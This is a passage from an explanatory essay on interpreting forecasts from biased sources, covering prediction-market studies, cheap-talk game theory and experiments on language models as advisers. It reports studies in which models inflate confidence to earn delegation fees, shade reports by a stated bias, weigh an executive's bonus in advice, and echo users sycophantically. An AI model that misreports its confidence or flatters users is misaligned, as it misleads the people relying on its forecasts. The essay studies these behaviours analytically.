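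*VPIN* is a faster version that a market maker can follow during the day. It divides trading into buckets of equal volume and averages the imbalance, |buys − sells| / volume, over recent buckets. A $500 bucket with $400 of buying and $100 of selling has an imbalance of 0.6. Both measures can mislead if uninformed traders all buy or all sell at the same time.

### 41.6 million trades on Kalshi

Kalshi is a US exchange for contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) analyses 41.6 million trades there from July 2021 to March 2026. O'Hara helped develop both PIN and VPIN. Unlike stock market data, Kalshi's records show which side accepted the other's quoted price. They also let researchers calculate what each side won or lost, because every contract eventually settles at $1 or $0.

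Bartlett and O'Hara compared *single-name* markets, which concern one company or person, with *broad-based* markets on subjects such as inflation, share indices and the price of Bitcoin. A few insiders may know the answer to a single-name question. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, for example, people could bet on whether Jeff Bezos would attend. After his stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, members bet, correctly, that Bezos would stay away, and the price of YES fell from about 70 cents to 30.

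| | Single-name | Broad-based |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | 15,516 | 462,651 |
| Market makers' profit per contract | 1.91 cents | 0.82 cents |
| Average price of YES minus how often YES won | 4.5 points | 0.2 points |
| YES won after very one-sided YES buying | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| YES won after very one-sided NO buying | 22.0% | 50.2% |

Price impact was about twice as large in single-name markets as in broad-based ones. After adjusting for volume and price level, an extra 1,000 contracts of net buying moved the log-odds by about 0.11 more in single-name markets, a difference of nearly three cents at a price of 50 cents. Almost none of the impact faded. The temporary part was statistically significant in only 7% of markets, barely more than the 5% expected by chance.

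Market makers earned more than twice as much per contract in single-name markets as in broad-based ones, before fees and assuming they held each contract until it settled. This is surprising because so many of their customers in single-name markets were informed. A market maker who sells YES at 50 cents to someone who knows the event will happen loses 50 cents. Market makers earned about 3 cents per contract from the gap between their buying and selling prices, enough to cover such losses only if no more than 6% of buyers were informed.

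The market makers' profit came from people who bet too heavily on YES. In single-name markets, customers who accepted a quoted price chose YES for 61% of contracts, but YES won in markets that made up only a third of the volume. Contracts priced in the forties paid out 37% of the time. These overpayments more than covered the market makers' losses to insiders, and even in the Bezos market they made a net profit of about $29,000.

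The overpayments don't always cover the losses. In another market, people bet on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" during an earnings call. A co-chief executive said "Warner Brothers", which did not count under the rules. Traders who understood this bought NO for the next 40 minutes, and the market makers lost about $85,000 during the call.

Such a large bias may have lasted because correcting it was risky. Selling only YES would have earned $9.9 million across the single-name markets, compared with $4.6 million for trading on both sides. But the results would have varied more than three times as much from market to market, and the worst losses all came in markets where the event happened. The bias also grew as the exchange expanded. A reader who knows about it can still treat a price in the forties as a probability of about 37%, much as the founder could allow for a known habit of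 encouragement.

Bartlett and O'Hara then tested whether one-sided trading is a sign of informed customers. They measured imbalance with VPIN, calculated over the previous 20 buckets of $500 each, and used only prices between 30 and 70 cents because nearly everyone trades in the same direction once the outcome is obvious. In single-name markets, market makers earned an average of $36 to $46 per bucket at most levels of imbalance but lost an average of $12 in the most one-sided fifth. In broad-based markets, imbalance made no difference to their earnings.

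The direction of the trading explains why. After very one-sided buying of YES in a single-name market, YES won 36% of the time, compared with 22% after one-sided buying of NO. In broad-based markets the two rates were almost identical. People who buy YES on a Bitcoin contract because the price has just risen may all be reacting to a rise that reverses before the contract settles.

The evidence for single-name markets is weaker than you might expect from the number of trades, because it comes from only 534 markets and many buckets share the same outcome. When Bartlett and O'Hara allowed for this, the link between direction and outcome was only just significant (p = 0.04). YES usually lost even after heavy YES buying, but the buying was still informative because YES won more often than it did after NO buying.

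One-sided trading can be misleading. In weather markets, price impact or VPIN alone would have made traders look like insiders. These markets had the highest price impact of any category, though nobody can have inside knowledge of tomorrow's temperature in Chicago. YES won 40% of the time after very one-sided YES buying and 66% of the time after one-sided NO buying. Bartlett and O'Hara's explanation is that weather traders all watch the same forecasts and temperature readings, so they trade in the same direction and sometimes follow a trend that then reverses.

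### Price moves that last and price moves that fade

*Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets* (Tsang and Yang, 2026) follows Polymarket's contract on a Trump victory through three events in 2024. After the first presidential debate in June, the price rose by as much as 11 cents, but four hours later it was only 2 cents higher than before. The attempt to assassinate Trump in July also added about 11 cents, and that increase lasted. When Biden left the race about a week later, people traded heavily in both directions and the price ended about 2 cents lower.

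The Glosten-Harris method gave matching results. The temporary part of the price impact was relatively large after the debate, while the lasting part was much larger after the assassination attempt. Tsang and Yang conclude that much of the debate jump was temporary pressure and that the later jump reflected a real change in beliefs. They also found that traders who stood to lose from a Trump victory were more likely to trade after the debate and to switch sides, so some of the orders probably came from people limiting their losses.

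Three events and a window of a few hours can't support a general rule. A price may fall back because new evidence has arrived, and it may also stay at a wrong level. On Kalshi, YES was overpriced for most of a typical single-name market's life. Any test that looked only for changes that fade would likewise miss a model's steady habit of encouragement.

### Why a price need not be an average belief

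Even without insiders or temporary pressure, a price can differ from what traders believe on average. The economist Charles Manski showed in 2006 that a price can reflect traders' beliefs weighted by how much money each trader bets, a result Tsang and Yang cite in their history of the election market.

A simple case shows how. Suppose that traders have equal budgets, care only about expected profit and spend everything they have. Those who think the chance of success is higher than the price p buy YES, and the rest buy NO for 1 − p. A dollar buys 1/p YES contracts or 1/(1 − p) NO contracts, and every YES needs a matching NO. The price therefore settles where

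(share of traders above p) / p = (share of traders below p) / (1 − p)

This holds when the share of traders whose probability estimates are above the price equals the price. If 60% of traders believe the launch has a 65% chance and 40% believe it has a 10% chance, the price is 60 cents, but the average belief is only 43%.

In general, a price of 60 cents means that 60% of these traders have beliefs between 60% and 100% and the rest have beliefs between 0% and 60%, so their average belief could be anywhere from 36% to 84%. If budgets differ, the 60% is a share of the money rather than of the traders, so a few rich optimists can raise the price. Under some conditions the price equals the average belief, but Tsang and Yang note that those conditions often fail in practice.

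### When the traders are AI models

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models can learn from each other's trades. Three models took turns trading a contract. Each had private information, and together they always had enough to determine the answer. An automated market maker adjusted the price using a rule based on the logarithmic score, so a model that considered only the current round did best by moving the price to its own belief.

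In the easiest version, each model saw one of three signals, and the contract paid out if at least two were positive. A first trader with a positive signal should move the price to 75%. A second trader who also has a positive signal can infer from that price that at least two signals are positive, and should move the price close to 100%.

In the hardest version, each model saw the other two models' signals but not its own, and the contract paid out only if exactly two of the three signals were positive. All three were positive. The first two traders should each set the price at 50%, and the third should work out from those prices that the contract won't pay out.

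In January 2026, the typical market's probability for the correct answer was nearly 100% in the two easier versions, 73% in a harder one and 50% in the hardest. In April, Galanis repeated the test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier versions, but in the hardest only 17% of markets ended within ten points of the truth, compared with 19% in January. The share of markets that were confidently wrong fell from 30% to 10%, and the share that ended near 50% rose from 38% to 66%.

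Stronger models have appeared since, so these results may be out of date. But they show that a cautious price, such as 50%, is hard to interpret. The traders may have had no useful information, or they may have had it collectively but failed to infer it from one another's trades.

In some markets the models could also post public comments, which had no measurable effect on accuracy. Models were most likely to reveal their signals in rounds three, six and nine, the possible final rounds. A trader that planned ahead would hold back until its own last trade, but models revealed more in round six even when they would trade again in round nine. Galanis takes this as evidence that the models were not planning ahead.

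### A model that echoes the user

The market maker's reasoning also applies to a single model's answers. *Prediction Markets as Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Madrigal-Cianci, Monsalve Maya and Breakey, 2026) classifies traders by how their effect on the price depends on the outcome, regardless of their intentions. Informed traders push the price up more when the event is going to happen, uninformed traders push it the same way either way, and manipulators push it away from the truth. An answer that repeats the user's opinion is like an uninformed trade if the model would have repeated it whether or not the user was right.

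Suppose a model echoes the user 60% of the time and otherwise reports a signal that is right 90% of the time. A founder tells the model that a launch will succeed, and the model either agrees or disagrees.

| | Probability if the founder is right | Probability if the founder is wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model agrees | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64 | 1.5 |
| Model disagrees | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 1/9 |

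Agreement multiplies the odds that the founder is right by only 1.5, while disagreement divides them by 9. If the founder had a 50% chance of being right beforehand, agreement raises it to 60% and disagreement lowers it to 10%.

If the model never echoed, its agreement would multiply the odds by 9 and its disagreement would divide them by 9. Echoing makes agreement weaker evidence but doesn't weaken disagreement, because an echo never disagrees. Echoing also makes disagreement less common: starting from even odds, the model disagrees in 20% of cases, compared with 50% if it never echoed. If it echoed 90% of the time, agreement would multiply the odds by only 1.09. Disagreement would still divide them by 9, but it would occur only 5% of the time.

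This result assumes that only the signal makes the model disagree. Suppose instead that the model echoes the user 55% of the time and contradicts the user 5% of the time for no good reason, perhaps because its developers trained it too hard against flattery. Agreement still multiplies the odds by about 1.5, but disagreement now divides them by only 4.6, about half the earlier factor.

Asking again may not help either. If each answer were an independent draw, five agreements would multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or 7.6. But if the founder's wording always or never triggers the echo, and the signal also stays the same, five agreements are no stronger evidence than one, because the answers share a cause, as with the weather traders.

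### Where the comparison breaks down

A trader who buys for a bad reason risks losing money, but a model that tells the founder 80% when it believes 60% usually loses nothing. The size of a trader's order is also somewhat informative, because buying 10,000 contracts risks more money than buying ten, whereas a model can write "95%" as easily as "60%". Asking the model to bet doesn't fully solve this, because it may bet against the probability it has just stated. Even real losses don't remove every bias, as the overbetting of YES on Kalshi shows.

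The market studies also relied on known outcomes. Bartlett and O'Hara could distinguish informed trading from the crowding in weather markets only because they knew how each contract had paid out. Many questions people ask a model never get a known answer. If a founder launches in spring, for example, no one learns how an autumn launch would have gone. For such questions, an evaluator has to estimate how often the model echoes its users, or how good its signal is, from other questions with known answers, and assume that the model behaves the same way on both. Sycophancy experiments can provide such estimates, but the rates may differ between a question about history and one about a founder's hopes.

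A market maker can't ask a customer to place the same order again without the original motive, but an evaluator can start a new conversation and describe the launch without mentioning the founder's opinion. The imaginary model then has nothing to echo, so its answer multiplies or divides the odds of success by 9. Reversing the asker's opinion, like reversing a stake, also helps. If the model predicts success to both an optimist and a pessimist, echoing can't explain its answer to the pessimist. Leaving out the founder's opinion may discard useful information, though, because a founder who has run three launches may know something that the written plan doesn't include.

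## What biased advisers say, and how to correct for it

A founder can learn something even from an adviser who shades forecasts without penalty, if the two want roughly the same thing. An adviser who only wants the founder to be a little more optimistic than the evidence warrants would not want the founder to bet the company on a hopeless product. Because they share that interest, the founder can believe some of what the adviser says.

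### Why free messages become vague

Crawford and Sobel (1982) turned this idea into the Crawford-Sobel model in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A *sender* sees a number between 0 and 1, the *state*, and sends a message to a *receiver*, who can't see the state. The receiver reads the message and chooses an action, also a number between 0 and 1. The message affects both sides only through that action. The receiver wants the action to equal the state, while the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed amount b. In the most common version, every state is equally likely, and each side loses the square of the distance between the action and its ideal action. In the founder's case, the state is the launch's chance of success and the action is the estimate the founder acts on.

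Suppose b is 0.12. If the founder believes every number, an adviser who sees 0.40 will report 0.52 and get what it wants. A founder who knows about the bias will subtract 0.12. An adviser who expects this will report 0.64, a founder who expects that report will subtract 0.24, and so on. *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) points out that knowing an expert's bias doesn't guarantee better communication, because the expert can respond by exaggerating further.

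Vague messages avoid this problem by making any exaggeration too large to help the adviser. Suppose the adviser can say only "low", which the founder takes to mean between 0 and 0.26, or "high", which means between 0.26 and 1. The founder acts on the midpoint, 0.13 or 0.63. An adviser who sees 0.20 would like the founder to act on 0.32. Saying "low" leaves the founder 0.19 below that and saying "high" puts the founder 0.31 above it, so the adviser truthfully says "low". An adviser who sees 0.30 would like the founder to act on 0.42, which is closer to 0.63 than to 0.13, so that adviser says "high", also truthfully.

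The boundary has to be in the right place. At a boundary t, the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages, so its ideal action, t + b, must lie halfway between the midpoints t/2 and (1 + t)/2:

t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b = 0.26

This is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone. With more than two intervals, each must be longer than the one below it by 4b. At b = 0.12 that is 0.48, so a third interval doesn't fit. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven intervals, while a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, so the founder learns nothing from the message. Because higher intervals are wider, good news is vaguer than bad news.

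Stock ratings such as "buy" and "hold" look much like these intervals. *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) showed that such categories can arise when investors are unsure whether an analyst has a conflict of interest, and that any such uncertainty rules out full disclosure. Under some conditions, an analyst with no conflict can credibly deliver bad news but never good news. Similarly, when a model echoes its users, its disagreement is stronger evidence than its agreement.

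### Eight language models as senders

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the sender and logged 39,569 calls. In each call, they gave the model the payoffs, a state and a bias of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12, and asked for one short message. They used three types of prompt: a neutral one with only the rules, one telling the model to maximise its own payoff, and one stating that accurate and honest communication was important. They tested every model on the same 200 states for each combination of bias and prompt.

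A program played the receiver afterwards, and no one acted on the messages at the time. The program learned from the logged messages which state each one tended to indicate, and was tested on messages it had not learned from. To measure informativeness, Hasani Balyani and colleagues divided the states into 20 equal bands and calculated what share of the uncertainty about the state's band each message removed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

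| Bias | Most intervals possible in equilibrium | Informativeness in that equilibrium | Informativeness of the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

These averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the format rules in 16% of its calls. The other models revealed far more information than the theory allows, with 4.5 times as much at the largest bias. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts.

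The models mostly stated the true value plus their bias. With a true value of 0.40 and a bias of 0.12, the typical message was "0.52". At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the numbers were within 0.002 of the true value plus the bias. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true value, so the sender gains nothing by exaggerating. The messages still became less informative as the bias grew, which suggests that the models didn't add exactly the same amount every time. Whether the prompt emphasised payoff or honesty made almost no difference.

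### Capability without propensity

One explanation is that the models couldn't work out the equilibrium. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested this by telling the models how many intervals the equilibrium consisted of, but not where the boundaries lay. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, then stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, at 84% or more for every bias. The four older models, which don't reason in this way, almost never stated a correct interval.

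At a bias of 0.01, the hint reduced the reasoning models' informativeness to between 0.52 and 0.57, close to the equilibrium value of 0.529. So they could produce the vague messages, but none did without the hint. They also understood the game, answering correctly 91% of the time when asked separately what action each side would want.

A model might produce the right intervals by recalling a textbook formula rather than by working out what the game requires. As a control, the researchers told the models to expect two more intervals than the true maximum. At a bias of 0.12, for example, they told the models to expect four, which is impossible because the first interval would need a negative length. Despite the false number, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated one of the true intervals in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 had been right in 65% to 80% of messages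 when given the correct number, but with the false number it wrote labels such as "Interval 9". It may have computed the intervals when the number was correct, or it may produce intervals for whatever number it is given.

Honesty gave the sender a smaller loss in this experiment, so these results don't show that the models preferred honesty to gain. The receiver had already learned how each model wrote, so it removed any constant exaggeration. At a bias of 0.12, a sender loses 0.12², or 0.0144, on average if it reveals the state, and 0.0496 if it uses the two intervals, because the receiver's guesses are then also less accurate. The hint increased the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias.

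The result also depends on how the receiver interprets the number. If a founder took each number at face value, a model that added its bias would get exactly the action its bias favored, except where the total went above 1. A report of "0.52" would therefore deceive that founder, while a reader who knew about the bias could correct for it. Since the prompts didn't specify how the receiver would interpret the message, we can't tell from this experiment whether the models were aiming to deceive the receiver, to be understood by one who would correct for the bias, or neither. Experiments that put models under pressure to lie test this more directly.

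### How a decoder hid the answer

The first analysis of the hint experiment gave the wrong result. The original decoder, the program that turned messages into actions, took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line between those numbers and the states. This worked well while the models wrote bare numbers. After the hint, some messages gave an interval, such as 0.51 to 0.74, which the decoder read as 0.51. Others said "Interval 7", which it read as 7. It then put both numbers on the same scale.

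At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the correct seven intervals, to six decimal places, in 80% of its messages. But under the original decoder, it appeared to use only two intervals, with an informativeness of 0.170. Correcting the decoder to treat intervals, labels and bare numbers separately raised the count to six and the informativeness to 0.540.

The program that counted intervals had a separate error. Its fixed penalty for each extra interval was so large compared with the data that the program could never find more than two, even for an artificial sender that used all seven perfectly. Another decoder represented messages by their general meaning rather than their numerical value, which made almost fully revealing messages look like noise.

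The researchers had chosen their methods before collecting any data, which protects against picking a method to suit the result. But this didn't prevent them from choosing one that couldn't decode the messages, and none of the checks within the analysis detected the problem. They found it by returning to the raw text, where they used a simple search to extract each stated interval and checked whether it matched a true interval and contained the state. This check involved no fitting, so a badly fitted decoder could not affect it.

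An evaluator who collects forecasts from models could easily make the same mistake. A script that takes the first number from "7 of 10 similar launches succeeded, so about 65%" will record 7. Models may also change how they phrase their answers when the stakes in the prompt change, and a script that misreads the new phrasing will make it look as if the stakes changed the forecast. An evaluator can guard against these errors by reading a sample of raw answers under each condition and testing the analysis on invented answers whose correct result is known.

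### Which biases can be subtracted

If a model's bias is constant, a founder can measure it by asking the model questions with known probabilities, then subtract it from the model's other answers.

Correcting for a bias that varies from case to case still leaves some error. Suppose the model's beliefs about different launches average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and it adds an average of 12 points to them, with a standard deviation of 10. If the additions are unrelated to the beliefs, and both follow a bell curve, only four-fifths of the variation in the reports comes from the beliefs. A report of 80% is 18 points above the average report of 62%, so the founder should add four-fifths of those 18 points to the average belief of 50%. This gives an estimate of about 64% for the model's belief, which will typically be off by about nine points. If the additions vary as much as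 the beliefs do, the estimate falls to 59% and the typical error rises to 14 points.

An evaluator may be able to identify what causes the variation. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) examines advice to executives whose pay depends on the decision. In one trial, projected income was $30,000 short of the target for the chief executive's $250,000 bonus, and cancelling a research programme would have saved $75,000. The model's reasoning covered this arithmetic before the long-term drawbacks of cancelling. The study found that models can openly present such a bonus as a business reason instead of treating it as an interest to set aside. A correction estimated from advice to this executive would be wrong for advice to a colleague with no bonus at stake, so an evaluator would need a separate correction for each kind of user.

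Some information is lost even when the reader knows exactly how the model misreports. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) studied an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. They told a language model its true chance of success and allowed it to report only high or low confidence. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. At that rate, if half of all tasks are easy and the model reports high confidence on all of them, only 64% of its high-confidence reports are for easy tasks, and the user cannot work out which ones. The researchers estimate that the misreporting eliminated 68% of the benefit of delegating tasks, and that 71% of this loss came from information that even a sophisticated user could not recover.

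Ranking models by their answers can also reward exaggeration. If several models each estimate their own chance of completing a project and the most confident one gets the work, it may go to the model that inflates its estimate most. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that when people differ in how easily they can game a measure, higher stakes make the measure reveal more about their gaming and less about the quality it is supposed to track.

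A correction can also stop working once advisers adapt to it. A founder who privately subtracts 12 points from a deployed model's forecast doesn't change the model. But if developers later train it on ratings from users who all discount its forecasts, a more inflated forecast may earn the better rating. Even a small penalty for misreporting could limit this escalation. In *Private Languages*, Bertomeu (2026) studied senders who are penalized for moving a report away from a private reference point, such as an analyst's own valuation model. Small penalties can bring communication close to full disclosure, but without any penalty the result is ordinary cheap talk. Training that discouraged a model from departing from its own estimate might work similarly, although a poor estimate would then pull the report in the wrong direction.

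Another way around a bias is to ask for a comparison. A model biased towards pleasing the founder may inflate its forecasts for two products, but if the bias is equally strong for each, it gives the model no reason to misreport which is better. Chakraborty and Harbaugh proved more generally that an expert with information on two or more subjects can always say something credible about how they compare, if three conditions hold. The listener must know the expert's preferences, those preferences must not depend on the facts, and small changes in the listener's estimates must never cause a sudden jump in the expert's gain. The result holds even if the expert favours one subject, because the listener can give less weight to praise for it.

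People don't always correct for a bias, even a well-known one. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, examined how investors traded after recommendations from stock analysts, who tend to be too positive. Large investors didn't react to "buy" recommendations and sold on "hold". Small investors took the ratings literally, buying on "buy" and doing nothing on "hold".

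### Advisers who want to look well informed

Concern for reputation doesn't fully solve the problem, even though an adviser who is often wrong will lose clients. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, showed that experts who care only about appearing well informed usually won't report everything they know, even if they have no stake in the decision and everyone eventually learns the outcome. In their main examples, the experts move their reports toward what people already expected, because an extreme prediction would make them look poorly informed.

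*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) tested this theory with 94 people in a laboratory. A computer picked one of two urns with equal probability and drew a ball from it. Each ball had a shell and a hidden core, each either blue or orange. The shell always matched the core in the informative urn, while its colour was unrelated to the core's in the other. A *reporter* saw the shell and reported a colour. Reporters had to report a blue shell truthfully but could call an orange one blue. An *evaluator* then saw the report and the core, and estimated the probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. The higher this estimate, the more the reporter earned.

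Both players knew whether 60% or 80% of the balls had blue cores. Suppose the reporter sees an orange shell and the evaluator trusts the report. A report that matches the core raises the evaluator's estimate from one-half to two-thirds, and a mismatch lowers it to zero. The reporter should therefore name the core's more likely colour.

| | 60% of cores are blue | 80% of cores are blue |
|---|---|---|
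| Chance of an orange core after an orange shell | 67% | 43% |
| Expected estimate if the reporter says "orange" | 44% | 29% |
| Expected estimate if the reporter says "blue" | 22% | 38% |
| Truthful plans with human evaluators | 49% | 37% |
| Truthful plans with trusting computer evaluators | 66% | 34% |

When 80% of the cores are blue, a reporter who has seen an orange shell still thinks the core is more likely to be blue, and does better by hiding the evidence. Honest reporting can be an equilibrium only if no more than 75% of the cores are blue. As the theory predicts, experienced reporters planned to be truthful more often when the core was harder to guess. But more than half of their plans were dishonest even when 60% of the cores were blue, where honesty could have been an equilibrium.

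Part of the reason was that, at 60%, the evaluators' actual estimates made honesty only about two points better than misreporting. When Meloso and colleagues replaced the evaluators with a program that treated every report as true, about two-thirds of plans were truthful. At 80%, the program made no real difference, because hiding an orange shell was still the better strategy.

Human evaluators also misjudged reporters who were wrong. When 80% of the cores were blue and a reporter wrongly said "blue", evaluators estimated on average a 30% chance that the urn was informative. Given how reporters actually behaved, the chance was 44%, because many of these reporters had seen an orange shell from the informative urn and concealed it. The evaluators seem to have taken accuracy as a sign of honesty.

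If a language model has learned to sound well informed, its forecasts might shift in the same way. Suppose nearly everyone expects a launch to fail, and the model has found unusual evidence that it will succeed. Shifting the forecast toward the expected answer would hide the evidence the founder most needs. Reversing the stakes wouldn't remove this shift, because the expected answer stays the same. An evaluator also can't assume that the shift is always toward the expected answer. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that experts who know how good they are may exaggerate instead, if their audience takes each report as their final opinion.

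Training on people's choices between two answers can also reward a chatbot for *seeming* well informed. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, analysed this as a contest between a chatbot that knows the answer and one that doesn't, judged by a person who knows enough to rule out some answers. They found that the informed chatbot can do best by telling the truth, but only if the judge chooses the more extreme answer when both seem plausible, which removes the advantage of a safe, moderate guess. Human raters may not choose this way. If they pick at random between two plausible answers, moderate answers regain their advantage, and a chatbot gains by telling raters what they already expect.

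## Learning from the user or pleasing the user

A founder who asks a model for a forecast often gives an opinion as well. Suppose a model reads a launch plan and gives the launch a 60% chance of success, but says 75% when the founder adds, "I think this will succeed." Some of that increase may be flattery. But the founder's opinion is also evidence, because founders know things about their products that aren't in the plan.

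The better founders' optimism predicts success, the more it should raise the forecast. Suppose that 90% of founders whose launches succeeded had expected success, as had 70% of those whose launches failed. The founder's optimism then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, which should raise the forecast from 60% to about 66%, so the other nine points of the rise to 75% are sycophancy. If only 45% of the founders whose launches failed had expected success, the optimism would double the odds and justify the whole rise.

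A changed answer is therefore not enough to prove sycophancy, although some researchers treat it as proof. *THESIS-MoE* (2026), for example, defines sycophancy as an answer change caused by the user stating a belief. Such a change is easy to measure, but this definition counts a model as sycophantic even when the user has told it something useful.

Training on human approval can reward agreement because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Sharma and colleagues showed this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), and found that models trained to predict people's preferences also tend to score such answers higher. Feng, Chen and colleagues, in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, found that reasoning before answering generally made models' final answers less sycophantic, but sometimes hid the sycophancy behind a misleading justification. Shapira,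 Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that models also give way to false claims from strangers, experts and software tools, so seeking the user's approval can't fully explain why they give way.

### Measuring the user's extra influence

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the two influences by checking each model against its own probabilities. It used questions with uncertain answers: how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether people would find some behaviour socially acceptable. Each question had an outcome X and a piece of evidence E, which usually made X more likely. In a negotiation, X might be that the speakers reach a deal, and E might be that both are willing to compromise.

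The model answers several separate questions about X and E. The numbers here are invented.

| Quantity | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, P(X) | How likely is a deal? | 50% |
| Likelihood, P(E given X) | If there is a deal, how likely is it that both were willing to compromise? | 80% |
| Alternative likelihood, P(E given not X) | If there is no deal, how likely is it that both were willing to compromise? | 40% |
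| Posterior, P(X given E) | If both are willing to compromise, how likely is a deal? | 75% |

(Atwell and colleagues also asked how likely E was overall, but their calculation works that out from the first three answers.) By Bayes' rule, those three answers imply a posterior of

0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67

The model's estimate was 75%, eight points away from the answer Bayes' rule gives using the model's own probabilities. This error measures whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, not whether they are correct, so it can also be used for moral questions with no agreed answer.

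Atwell and colleagues then asked for the posterior in three ways. The first prompt gave no opinion. The second said that a person with a common first name, such as Emma, believed X would happen because of E. The third replaced the name with "I". The *user effect* is the log-odds of the answer to the third prompt minus the log-odds of the answer to the second.

| Model | Effect of a third party's opinion | User effect | Where the user effect moves 50% |
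|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 52% |

All six user effects were statistically significant, but they ranged from a shift of two points to one that would change most decisions. Their size also depended on how the researchers asked the questions. When they asked a model each question five times, with some randomness in its answers, the smallest Llama's user effect fell from 1.163 to 0.350, while Claude Haiku's rose from 0.069 to 0.115. All of these models are small or out of date, so the method is probably more useful now than the numbers.

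### When sycophancy moves a model closer to the right answer

The average Bayesian error was about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, with or without the user's opinion, so the models' probabilities didn't fit together well even without the opinion. But this average combines two opposite effects. For GPT-4o mini, the user's opinion increased the error by 0.097 when the model had already put too much weight on the evidence, and reduced it by 0.104 when the model had put too little.

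Suppose a model's Bayesian answer is 70%, but it reports 60% when the user gives no opinion. A user effect the size of Mistral's raises the report to 68%, which cuts the error from 10 points to 2. If the model started at 80%, the same effect would raise the report to 85% and increase the error from 10 points to 15.

Much of this result follows from arithmetic. Atwell and colleagues looked at cases where the opinion had raised the answer. Raising an answer that is already too high must increase the error, while raising one that is too low must reduce it unless the new answer overshoots by a lot.

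The motive can make forecasts worse as well as better. In this experiment, the user always believed in the outcome that the evidence was meant to support. If the user had expected no deal, and the effect had been equally strong in that direction, the model that started at 60% would have reported 51%, and its error would have grown from ten points to 19. The motive would improve forecasts only for users who already leaned toward the right answer, and they need the forecast least.

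### What the third-party comparison can miss

Subtracting the effect of Emma's opinion makes sense only if the user's opinion deserves the same weight as hers. A founder probably knows more about the launch than a stranger does. In the first example, the founder's optimism justified a rise of 0.25 in log-odds. If a stranger's optimism justified 0.05, a reasonable model would show a user effect of 0.20, the same as Phi-4's. The BASIL prompts gave the user no special connection to the case, so there was less reason to give the user's opinion extra weight, but doing so could still have been justified.

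The comparison can also underestimate sycophancy. Users who mention only Emma's opinion may well share it, and Atwell and colleagues expected some models to respond to that hint. A model that flatters its users might then agree with Emma because her view suggests theirs, and subtracting her effect would remove part of the flattery. GPT-4o mini moved by 0.323 when the opinion was a third party's and only 0.075 more when it was the user's. It may give opinions much the same weight whoever holds them, or it may have already inferred the user's opinion from the third party's.

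Another problem is that, in the main version of the test, the no-opinion prompt told the model to suppose that the evidence was true, while the other two prompts mentioned it only as someone's reason for a belief. A model that doubted the reason would give a lower answer, which might explain why both Llama models moved slightly away from Emma's view. This difference in wording also makes the error figures harder to interpret, because the Bayesian answer assumes that the evidence is true. The user effect avoids the problem because it compares prompts that differ only in who holds the belief.

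Shapira and colleagues removed the hint by making the user and the third party disagree. They took multiple-choice questions that four recent models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6) had answered correctly. In one test, the user backed one wrong answer and a third party, such as a university professor, backed another. When the models changed their answers, they chose the more trustworthy source's answer more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin.

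When only one person made a false claim, the models followed it more often if it came from the user than if it came from a friend or stranger with no credentials. This looks like a real user effect, but apparent expertise had a much stronger effect, as models followed experts, textbooks and lookup tools far more often than they followed the user. A user who merely reported a tool's answer also swayed most models nearly as much as the tool itself did. A founder who writes "our analytics software puts this at 90%" might therefore raise a model's forecast substantially without showing any analysis.

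*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) also held an opinion fixed and changed only who was said to hold it, this time using moral questions and eight models. It argues that yielding and resisting both come from a single process of updating beliefs. If that is right, a test that only counts how often a model yields can't show why it yields.

### Advice with a stated accuracy

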